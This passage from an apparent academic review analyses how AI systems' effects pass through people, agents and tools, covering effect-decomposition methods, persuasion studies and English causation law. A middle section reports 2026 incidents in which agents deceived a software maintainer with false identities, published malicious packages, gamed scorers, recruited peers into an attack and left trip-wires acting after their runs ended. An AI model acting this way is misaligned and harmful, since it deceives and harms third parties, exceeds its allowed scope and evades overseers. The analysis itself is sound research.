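Even a perfect record of past treatments would not generally be enough to calculate an agent-specific effect. The patient's condition on the second day affects his survival directly, and it also affects what the clinician does. In World 3, the direct effect on survival has to come from the condition that follows C, and the clinician's response has to come from the condition that follows E, but no patient can be critical and stable at the same time. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the data cannot determine the effect if the outcome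 comes more than one step after the action, and add that experiments would not help.

A single step shows what is missing. Suppose a large trial finds that 30 in 100 patients recover on one treatment and 60 in 100 on another. If a patient took the first treatment and didn't recover, we can't tell from these rates whether the second would have cured him.

- The 30 patients who recover on the first treatment might all be among the 60 who recover on the second. The second would then cure 30 of the 70 patients whom the first fails, or 43%.
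- The 60 patients who recover on the second treatment might instead all be among the 70 whom the first fails. It would then cure 60 of those 70, or 86%.

Both answers fit the trial perfectly, because nobody receives both treatments in the same circumstances.

Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such answers by assuming "noise monotonicity". Each variable in their model depends on its causes and on a random number, which we can think of as luck. They assume that we can order the variable's possible values so that more luck never produces a lower value, whatever the causes are. In the trial, a patient lucky enough to recover on the worse treatment would then also recover on the better one, so the answer is 43%. If the assumption holds for every variable in the model, and we know the orders, the data determine the agent-specific effect for a particular case.

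This assumption is easy to accept for recovery, where living is clearly better than dying, but harder to accept for a choice between antibiotics and a ventilator, which have no natural order. Data on states and actions can't refute it, because Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that every decision process of this kind has a model that satisfies noise monotonicity and predicts the same data.

Given a model and a record of what happened, their algorithm works as follows:

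1. Draw a set of luck values that would have produced the recorded events.
2. Keep the same luck, replace the original action with the new one, and run the model forward. Note what the chosen agents do.
3. Run the model again with the same luck and the original action. Make the chosen agents repeat the actions noted in step 2, and make the others repeat what they actually did.
4. Note whether the outcome of interest occurs.

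The algorithm repeats this many times and calculates how often the outcome occurs. If the outcome also occurred in reality, we subtract 1. The experiments used 100 repetitions for each effect.

### Testing the measure

In the first experiment, six simulated agents moved from left to right through a grid of connected points. They succeeded if exactly two arrived at each of three final points. They shared a strategy for spreading out, but each sometimes moved at random, from 5% of the time for the first agent to 30% for the sixth. Triantafyllou and colleagues collected 500 failed attempts and looked for single alternative moves that would probably have turned failure into success. They found 854 with a total effect of at least 0.75.

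The researchers had written the simulation themselves, so they could compare their estimates with the correct answers and see what happened when their assumptions were wrong. When they misjudged each agent's rate of random moves by up to 5 percentage points, the estimates were still reasonably accurate, especially where the true effect was small. Assuming the wrong order of values could cause much larger errors. Reversing the correct order caused little error, as expected, because their formula gives the same answer for an order and its reverse.

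The second experiment simulated the treatment of sepsis. At each step the AI recommended one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The agents succeeded if the patient survived for 20 rounds or went home sooner. The researchers trained the AI on a version of the simulator that exaggerated the benefits of antibiotics and understated those of vasopressors, so that the clinician would have mistakes to correct. They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. From the failed cases, they selected 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that had a total effect of at least 0.8.

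At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's actions with a total effect above 0.8 had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, changing the AI's recommendation would probably have kept the patient alive, and changing only the clinician's later actions would have done nearly as much. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose. When the clinician accepted every recommendation, it was zero, but the path-specific measure was still positive.

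The 40% figure describes a selected group of actions, because every case ended in failure and every alternative had a large total effect. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary recommendation works through the clinician. Success was also defined narrowly. For a patient who died in round 8, it meant surviving that round, not recovering.

The clinician was also a simple program, with a trust level that set how readily it overrode the AI and was the same in every state. A real clinician would presumably override more often when a recommendation looked dangerous, which could make the clinician's part in the outcome larger or smaller. The researchers didn't know the true causal model of the simulator, so they had to choose an order for each variable's values. They repeated the analysis with five random sets of orders and found similar patterns.

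Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could show how much a clinician trusts an AI. But calculating it requires a model of the clinician's policy, which would already give an estimate of how often she overrides the AI.

### Dividing up the whole effect

The clinician-specific effect doesn't tell us what accounts for the rest of a total effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the total between all the agents' later actions and the changes in the state. If we write Y(action, responses) for the expected outcome, the division is

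```
Total:           Y(new, new)  -  Y(original, original)
Through agents:  Y(original, new)  -  Y(original, original)
Through states:  Y(new, new)  -  Y(original, new)
```

Here "new" responses are those that all the agents would make after the new action. The last two lines add up to the first because Y(original, new) cancels out. The direct and indirect effects in the recommender example added up in the same way, because we measured one of them with the new action already in place.

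In one simulated case of sepsis, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. If she had overridden it and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this 0.82, about 0.374 passes through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and about 0.446 through the patient's condition. The AI counts as one of the clinician's intermediaries because the action under study is hers.

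The division depends on the convention of changing the agents' responses first. If the patient who died after an operation would have survived it in a stable condition, then either the clinician's acceptance of the drug or the patient's better condition would have been enough to save him. The formula would give the whole effect to the agents, but it would give the whole effect to his condition if that were changed first. A different convention could therefore give values other than 0.374 and 0.446 in the sepsis case.

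We may also want to know how much of the effect that passes through the agents to attribute to each one. Their separate effects often don't add up to their joint effect. Among 8,728 alternative actions in another set of sepsis simulations, the sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation. It adds the agents one at a time, measures how much each contributes when added, and averages each agent's contribution over every possible order.

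Suppose that changing only the clinician's later actions raises the chance of success by 0.1, changing only the AI's has no effect, and changing both raises it by 0.4. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Order | Clinician adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| AI first | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The shares add up to the total of 0.4. The Shapley value is the only method that always divides the whole total, gives nothing to agents who never add anything, gives equal shares to agents with equal contributions, bases each agent's share only on what that agent adds, and never lowers that share when the agent's contributions grow. These are reasonable requirements for dividing a total, but they don't show that the outcome is made up of separate parts. For example, the AI in the table gets 0.15 for a change that would have achieved nothing without the clinician's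 change.

In the case with the 0.82 effect, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should bear only 73.5% of the blame for her action. This implies that about 0.22 of the effect passes through the AI's later actions and 0.16 through her own. Whether blame should follow these proportions is a moral question.

They use a different principle for the part that passes through the patient's condition, asking how much of the uncertainty about this part would disappear if we knew the chance events behind each step. In this case nearly all of it would disappear at step 13, so step 13 gets nearly all the credit. This identifies the step we would most need to know about to predict the effect. The method can't divide an effect that involves no uncertainty, however many steps the effect passes through.

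### A planner that only gives instructions

The same paper includes an experiment with a language model that can act only by giving instructions. The model, a version of Llama 2, plans deliveries for two actors trained by reinforcement learning. The actors move around a grid, collecting coloured objects from boxes and taking them to matching destinations. On the way they cross coloured areas with random penalties, which are much smaller if the actor is carrying an object of the same colour.

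In the original run, the planner told both actors to fetch pink objects and deliver them to the pink destination. The researchers then made the second actor pick up a green object instead. The planner detected this and sent the actor to the green destination. In one replay, the total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0. The green object was worth less, but the actor had a shorter journey and incurred smaller penalties.

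Part of this effect passed through the states, because the actor now carried a green object. The rest passed through the agents, and the Shapley value attributed all of it to the second actor. The first actor got none because it had not changed its behaviour, and the planner got none even though it had changed its instruction and the second actor had obeyed. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that the planner can't directly influence the environment. If we change its instruction but make the actor repeat its original movements, the reward stays the same. If we copy the actor's new movements, they already include the effect of the new instruction.

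The researchers then intervened on the planner, making it tell the second actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same as before, but now all of it passed through the second actor's response.

This seriously limits the measure's use on chatbots. In a model like this one, words affect the environment only through the actions of whoever carries them out. A system that only gives instructions therefore gets a share of zero when it is an intermediary, however much its words matter. When its own words are the action under study, their entire effect passes through other agents. Neither result measures how much the system contributed compared with the person who acted.

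The obedient actor was assigned all of the effect attributed to the agents, whereas the obedient clinician in the sepsis simulation was assigned none. The difference comes from how the modeller describes obedience. In the sepsis model, the clinician obeys by not overriding the AI, whose recommendation then reaches the patient directly. The AI can therefore be assigned a share of the effect, although it only makes recommendations. In the grid, the actor's action is its own movement, even when it is obeying.

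A nurse who gives a patient the dose recommended by a chatbot could be modelled as either a mechanism or an agent. If we define her action as "don't override", it is the same whatever the chatbot recommends, and none of the effect passes through her. If we define it as "give 10 milligrams", it changes with the recommendation, and the whole effect passes through her. Her behaviour is identical in both models. We therefore can't use the measure to decide whether an obedient person should be treated as a mechanism or an agent, because the modeller has already decided this in describing what she does.

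The calculation also takes much more computation as the number of agents grows, because an exact Shapley value requires considering every possible group of agents. In the planner experiment, running the language model took more than 90% of the time needed to produce each replay. Approximate methods exist, and Triantafyllou and colleagues expect the amount of computation to be manageable for small teams of people and AI systems.

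### Influence on what someone does

A simpler approach is to measure how much one agent's action changes another's, without following the effect further. Jaques and colleagues studied this kind of influence in 2019 as a motivation for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Triantafyllou and colleagues distinguish their measure from influence on another agent's action because theirs covers how much an action influences the outcome through other agents.

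An AI's influence on a person's actions can be very different from its effect on the outcome. Suppose an AI's recommendation makes a clinician switch from one antibiotic to another that works equally well. The AI has a large influence on what she does but no effect on the patient. Another recommendation might make a clinician only slightly more likely to order a test, but the test might save the patient's life whenever she orders it.

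The simpler measure is more practical because we can observe what a clinician prescribes long before we know how the patient fares, and we don't need a model of the disease. It also suits cases where changing someone's behaviour matters in itself. For example, we might object to a chatbot that gets people to vote a certain way even if their votes don't change the election result.

### Influence on what someone can do

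Another approach counts the options that agents take away from one another. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, apply it to robots, vehicles and pedestrians. In their simulations, each agent on a grid can stay where it is or move up to four squares in any of four directions, which gives it 17 possible moves. Some of these would cause a collision. The score for an actor's influence on somebody else is

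```
(moves open by default  -  moves actually open)  /  moves open by default
```

"By default" means that the actor does what we would expect and everyone else acts as they did. In these simulations, the default is to stay still. If a robot's movement reduces a pedestrian's safe moves from ten to eight, the robot's score is 0.2. A negative score means the actor has given the pedestrian more safe moves.

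George and colleagues designed the measure for groups because individual scores can miss an obvious influence. In one of their examples, a robot and a pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. Neither gets a score alone, because the moves would remain blocked if only one stayed still. They get a score as a group, because the moves would open up if both stayed still. George and colleagues call this coupled influence. An agent has mediated influence if it scores nothing alone but adds to the score of a group that already has a score.

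In a simulation of a robot crossing the paths of seven pedestrians, the robot restricted only three of them according to the individual scores, but all seven according to the group scores. In further simulations with eight agents, such group effects were most common when the agents were close together and crossing aggressively.

The count depends only on which moves are open, so persuasion that leaves them all open scores zero. George and colleagues don't discuss this, but suppose we add speaking to the list of actions, and Jones tells Smith the lie that leads him to shoot Clifford. Smith could shoot or hold fire before the lie, and he can still do either after it. The number of options hasn't changed, so the numerator is zero and Jones scores zero, however reliable the lie is. The same is true of any chatbot that changes what people want or believe without making any of their options impossible.

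In Lorini and Sartor's fruit example, by contrast, the first agent eats the apple and leaves the second with a banana and a pear. The second agent has lost one of three options, so the first agent scores one third. Lorini and Sartor's logic counts both eating the apple and telling the lie as influence if we assume the second agent acts rationally, but this measure counts only eating the apple.

The measure also gives persuaders a score of zero when other people do the blocking. Suppose Jones talks two friends into standing in Clifford's way. To calculate Jones's score, we remove his words but hold the friends' actions fixed. The friends still block Clifford, so they get a score but Jones doesn't. Adding him to their group doesn't increase its score, so he doesn't have mediated influence either. The measure therefore leaves out the effects that Triantafyllou and colleagues set out to capture,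 in which one agent's action changes another's.

A robber's threat is harder to classify. If the cashier can still refuse to open the till, the robber has removed none of her options and scores zero. We could count an option as infeasible if it is likely to get her shot, but then we have to decide how dangerous an option must be to be excluded. This problem doesn't arise on George and colleagues' grid, where a move is feasible unless it leads to a collision.

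Removing an option may also make no difference to what someone does. A clinician who finds a cabinet locked has fewer drugs to choose from, even if she would never have used the ones inside. The three approaches give different answers when an AI system affects her in different ways:

| What the AI system does | Changes her action? | Changes the patient's outcome through her? | Removes an option? |
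|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades her to use an equally good drug | Yes | No | No |
| Persuades her to use a worse drug | Yes | Yes | No |
| Locks away a drug she would never have used | No | No | Yes |

George and colleagues call their measure simplistic. They propose using it to search large sets of traffic data for cases that deserve closer study, which it suits because it needs no model of how anyone makes decisions. For a chatbot, however, a search based on lost options would miss every case in which the chatbot influenced someone only by persuasion.

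## What AI systems have brought about through people, other agents and tools

Counting lost options does not detect persuasion, but a randomised experiment can measure it. Researchers assign some people to talk to a persuader and others to talk about something neutral, then compare what the two groups do. This is a good way to find out whether an outcome would have happened anyway, but it reveals little about what AI systems do when nobody has told them to persuade anyone. Most of the evidence about that comes from incidents in the summer of 2026.

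### Persuading people in experiments

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, usually for about 15 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to raise that rating, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

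The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
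| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' lead seems to come from how much they wrote. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. They also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more.

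The claims didn't have to be true to persuade participants. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were free to reject what they read, but they weren't good at telling which claims were false. Their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the number of false claims.

The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or to canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0).

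This effect came entirely through the participants' choices, because only they could give the money away. Compared with the control group, which shows what people would have given anyway, Claude's words made an average difference of about 21 pence. We can't tell which donors gave because of Claude, since each had only one conversation.

The experiment also can't show that Claude had an aim of its own. The researchers told it to persuade people to donate, using concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Comparing it with the control group can't show this either, because the AI system there had a different topic as well as a different instruction. To find out whether Claude would press people to donate unprompted, we would have to let it discuss the charity without asking it to raise money.

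Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1, and those who had talked to Claude no longer gave detectably more. But the charity kept the first donations, so an AI system can have a lasting effect through a person even if it changes their mind only briefly.

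These are post-policy effects, so they might not persist with disclosure. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. This is some evidence that the effects would persist, but readers who know that an AI system wrote a message may still not know that someone instructed it to change their minds.

Anthropic has described simulations in which AI agents worked through others in ways their developers didn't want. In one, an agent coached people to disclose confidential information. In another, an agent mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Such simulations can show what an agent tries to get people to do, but they are poor evidence of how real people would respond.

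### Persuading an AI agent

AI agents can also be targets of persuasion. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent changes how it does a later, unrelated task. The agent first gave its view on a controversial subject, such as whether governments should regulate online privacy. It then read either neutral text or an argument for the opposite view, and committed to a position in its own words. Finally, it researched a topic on the web or wrote code.

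In web research, persuasion made the agents take 56% longer and visit 16.3% more domains than a baseline. In coding, they finished faster but made larger revisions. There is no sign that these effects were intended. Another model wrote the arguments to change the agent's opinion, and the arguments had almost nothing to do with the later task. The direction of the effect would also have been hard to predict. Jeong and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical persuaded agent that consults fewer sources, but the agents in their experiment visited more.

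It isn't clear that the effect passed through the agent's opinion. Agents that were easier to persuade didn't reliably change their later behaviour more. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 nano, the small model used in the main experiments, 52% of trials ended in a lasting change of opinion even without a persuasive tactic, compared with 63% to 69% with one. For another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, every tactic produced fewer lasting changes than using no tactic. Some of what looks like persuasion in these models is probably just instability. Larger models may behave differently.

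### Pressure on a maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has reported that an agent put pressure on real people. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of simulated hacking challenges with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The test affected some people who had no part in it.

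In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 mistook an open-source software project for part of its challenge and submitted malicious code to the project's maintainer, who decides which contributions to accept. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir and used a second false identity to defend itself. Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request to add it.

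The agent tried to get the code accepted, but the maintainer refused. The attempt still had some smaller effects, such as Demir's doubts. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical paper showing that a suspicious outsider responded cautiously by testing some malicious code, but the test briefly gave the agent usable access to the environment he was using.

We don't know whether the maintainer would have accepted the code if Demir had stayed silent. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

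Strong evidence suggests that the agent aimed to influence the maintainer. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent timed its false endorsements to look like independent feedback. This timing would be pointless unless someone would read the endorsements and take them into account. The agent also posted more of them after the warning, which is the kind of adaptation Kenton and colleagues look for.

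Part of this evidence comes from a smaller model's summaries of the model's reasoning. The Record notes that Anthropic's own research has often found such reasoning inaccurate. But here the false identities and the posts support the same conclusion.

It is less certain that the agent meant to deceive a real person. AISI found mixed evidence about when the agent understood that its actions were real and when it thought they were part of a fictional test. The agent intentionally pressed the maintainer to accept its code. But if it thought he was a character in an exercise, it did not intentionally deceive a member of the public, just as Davidson's officer did not intentionally sink the *Bismarck*.

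Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, or specifically told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions. AISI chose unusually permissive conditions, so 10 runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes a milder case, which occurred outside of testing. An agent offers its services to open-source maintainers, cites its earlier contributions as credentials and accepts payment in cryptocurrency. Neither its GitHub profile nor its commercial website discloses that it is an AI agent. The concealment may not affect whether a maintainer accepts its code, since the maintainer may just think the code is good.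 Whoever set the agent up may also have decided to conceal that it is an AI.

### Agents that recruited other agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking challenges and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which worked with the research organisation Redwood Research on the investigation.

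Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

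The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would provide information for the group. Some recruiters applied considerable pressure. One argued to an agent that it had no score left to lose and that its help would save hundreds of others.

METR examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

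Nobody ran the same test without the message board, so it is hard to know how many agents would have acted the same way without the messages. Most of the activity came from a single model, and copies of one model with similar problems may behave alike without influencing each other. But the timing suggests that the messages mattered, because hundreds of agents switched from other work to Hugging Face once one agent had reproduced another's method and posted it.

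METR also concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. These achievements seem to belong to several agents together, as Troquard's account allows. But this doesn't mean that any particular agent was essential. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% to about 5% as other coordinators became more active, so the attack might well have gone ahead without that coordinator.

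The assignments and the recruiters' appeals are direct evidence that some agents aimed to influence others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The trouble they caused Hugging Face was a side effect, but by Ward and colleagues' definition, they still intended to get into the company's systems if they would have had no reason to attack had access been certain anyway.

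These conclusions depend on more records than any person could read in full, so METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

### Tools that carried on, and tools that went too far

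In the July incident, some agents also made tools that kept acting after the agents themselves had stopped. An agent's run ended soon after it submitted its answer, before it could see how the scorer worked. METR found that some agents set up automatic "trip-wires" that went off when they submitted and sent information about the scorer back to the message board after their runs ended. According to Greenblatt, agents recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their runs deliberately for this purpose.

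The trip-wire was a mechanism by the test for a second agent, because it made no choices and would have sent its information whether or not anyone still wanted it. The recruit made a choice, as did the agents who later decided what to do with the information. Without the trip-wire, the board would not have got this information from that run.

The trip-wire is also good evidence of aim. The agent that set it had stopped by the time the information arrived, and only others could use it, so the agent could not have been trying to improve its own score. However, a recruit may only have wanted to do what the recruiter asked, in which case the aim of informing the group belonged to the recruiter.

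Other traces had an effect only because later agents chose to use them. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and files with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. The Record also reports that an agent wrote rules for its fellow agents about sharing a limited resource and asked them to share any solutions. These messages were intended for other agents, unlike a note that an agent leaves for itself.

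A tool can also affect people its maker has never heard of. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to break into the systems of a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did. It published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware.

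People had set up the scanner in advance and it followed its rule, so nobody at the firm chose to run this particular package. The package would not have run on any of the 15 systems if Mythos 5 had not published it. But the model had not aimed at the firm, since it didn't know the firm existed.

Mythos 5 was still running, however, and used credentials the package had collected to get further into the firm's systems. The first intrusion was an unintended effect of the tool. The model carried out the second deliberately, though it mistook the scanner for part of the exercise.

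Early in the run, the model noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and never reconsidered. In another of the three incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real, which suggests that it had not intended to harm anyone real. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on.

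Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but its later assessment was harsher. It identified "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic was most concerned about the published package. A reckless system does not have to aim at the harm it causes, but it has evidence of the danger and goes ahead anyway, unlike someone who writes a script with no reason to think that anyone will be hurt.

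## Who is responsible when another agent's choice comes between

When a malicious package runs automatically on a stranger's computer, we can trace the harm back to whoever published it. Responsibility is harder to decide when a person knowingly does something that someone else suggested or made possible. English criminal law has a fairly clear rule for such cases, which judges re-examined in 2026. Computer scientists and logicians have also proposed definitions of responsibility, which differ mainly in what they assume about the person in between.

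### A free, deliberate and informed act

The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in 2007. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a man told Kennedy that he wanted "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin, warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, and handed it over. The man injected himself and died. The Lords held that someone who supplies a drug is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes it and dies.

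As the Court of Appeal explains in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the criminal law generally assumes that informed adults of sound mind decide for themselves how to act, so it doesn't treat anyone else as causing their decisions. The Lords quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging a person to do something may make it much more likely, but doesn't cause it "in the sense in which one causes a kettle of water to boil". They also quoted *Causation in the Law*, in which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second person intends to exploit the situation and isn't acting in concert with the first.

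The rule doesn't protect someone who acts through a child, a person not fully responsible for his actions, or a person acting under duress, deception or mistake. Lawyers call such an intermediary an innocent agent. Suppose a man labels a syringe of poison as insulin and asks a nurse to inject a patient with it. The nurse gives the injection, but the law treats the man as the murderer, much as if he had given it himself.

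Jones also used deception when he told Smith that Clifford was planning to murder him. But this probably wouldn't make Smith an innocent agent, because he knew he was shooting a man, and fear of a future attack doesn't normally justify a claim of self-defence. English law would treat Smith as the murderer and Jones as an accomplice. An accomplice can be guilty of murder too, so Jones wouldn't escape punishment just because Smith made the final choice.

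Accomplice liability depends on someone else having committed a crime. The man who injected himself had not committed one, so Kennedy could not be his accomplice. Kennedy had not caused the death either, so he was not guilty of homicide. Separate offences partly fill this gap. Supplying heroin and encouraging suicide are both crimes whether or not anyone dies.

### Deceived about the danger or about the adviser

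The *Field* case tested how much a person has to know for his act to count as informed. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, and persuaded him to change his will in Field's favour. Farquhar died in 2015 after drinking strong whisky and taking Dalmane, a sedative. Field admitted to the pretence and to secretly drugging Farquhar, but denied killing him.

A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. The judge had told the jurors they could find that giving Farquhar the whisky was a cause of his death even if he had agreed to drink it, unless he knew that Field meant it to kill him. Appeal judges upheld the conviction in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a companion has promised to rescue him, when the companion secretly intends to let him drown.

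The 2026 panel rejected the comparison. The swimmer goes in because of his companion's promise, and because the promise is false, the swim is more dangerous than he thinks. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, which he often did. There was no evidence that he thought he was in danger or was relying on Field to help him. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* reports that the Supreme Court agreed later in 2026. Lord Leggatt said that the effects of alcohol don't depend on the intention of the person who pours it.

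If Field secretly gave Farquhar the sedative Dalmane, Farquhar never decided to take it. He also would not have been fully informed about the whisky, because the hidden sedative made drinking it more dangerous. The Court of Appeal described the secret drugging as a straightforward basis for a murder charge, but the trial judge had not asked the jury to decide whether it had happened.

These judgments distinguish what a person knows about his own act from what he knows about the person encouraging it. Farquhar would presumably have refused the whisky if he had known what the prosecution says Field intended, but under them that deception doesn't make his decision uninformed. Causal games treat knowledge of another agent's aims differently. The recommender's user, for example, decides whether to trust a post partly by considering what the platform is trying to do.

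If courts applied the same distinction to AI advisers, a chatbot that understated a drug's danger would deprive its user of an informed choice, but one that described the drug accurately and recommended it because the manufacturer was paying the operator would not. The two agents that approached open-source maintainers differ in the same way. The agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, so a maintainer who accepted it would have been deceived about the danger. The agent that offered its services for cryptocurrency concealed only that it was an AI, so a maintainer who accepted sound code from it would have known what he was accepting.

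The law is less orderly than the rule suggests. Cherkassky criticises the courts for applying causation inconsistently in *Kennedy* and two other cases where the original unlawful act was minor. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a man chose euthanasia after an acid attack had left him paralysed, and appeal judges held that a jury could still find that the attacker had caused his death. Critics say this decision departed from *Kennedy*. The Court of Appeal notes that prosecutors have recently brought homicide charges over suicides that followed long periods of domestic abuse. In such cases the victim may understand exactly what she is doing, but it is much harder to say that she acts freely.

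### When both people are responsible

In English law, someone who acts through an innocent agent commits the crime himself, but is usually an accomplice if the agent is guilty. Under Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, a person can commit a crime through another person whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. A general can therefore be guilty of committing a massacre even if the soldiers who carried it out are guilty too.

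Judges at the Court have applied this provision to leaders who control an organisation whose members obey almost automatically. Any one soldier may be free to refuse, but if another will take his place, the leader can bring about the crime without controlling any particular soldier. Stit logic can't express this kind of control as a guarantee, because its independence assumption allows all the soldiers to refuse at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also replaceable, but their coordinator seems to have been too, so it is doubtful whether it controlled the attack in this sense.

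The philosopher Michael Moore criticises the English rule more directly in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), arguing that nothing in the nature of causation explains why a free choice should break a causal chain. Choices have causes, as Davidson also thought, and someone else can supply those causes. For Moore, causation comes in degrees, so a person's contribution can diminish over a long chain, but it doesn't end abruptly when someone else makes a choice.

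Defenders of the rule can reply that it was always about legal responsibility, not about causation in nature. Williams wrote only that the law regards a voluntary act as starting a new chain "within the doctrine of responsibility". According to the Court of Appeal, the legal scholar Simester defends the rule as a way of limiting criminal responsibility to what is truly the defendant's own act, leaving people who help or encourage to the law of accomplices.

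This reply answers Moore's objection about causation, but it means the rule can't explain why suppliers and persuaders are not responsible. If "he didn't cause the death" only means the law won't hold him responsible for it, we still need a reason for not holding him responsible. The best reason in Kennedy's case is probably that adults should be free to take risks without everyone who helps them becoming a criminal. That reason is weaker if the helper has spent months manipulating the person's choices.

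### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Formal accounts of causation on a particular occasion usually begin with a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an early version of it. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can set some of the other variables so that the outcome would not have happened without the event, but would still have happened with it.
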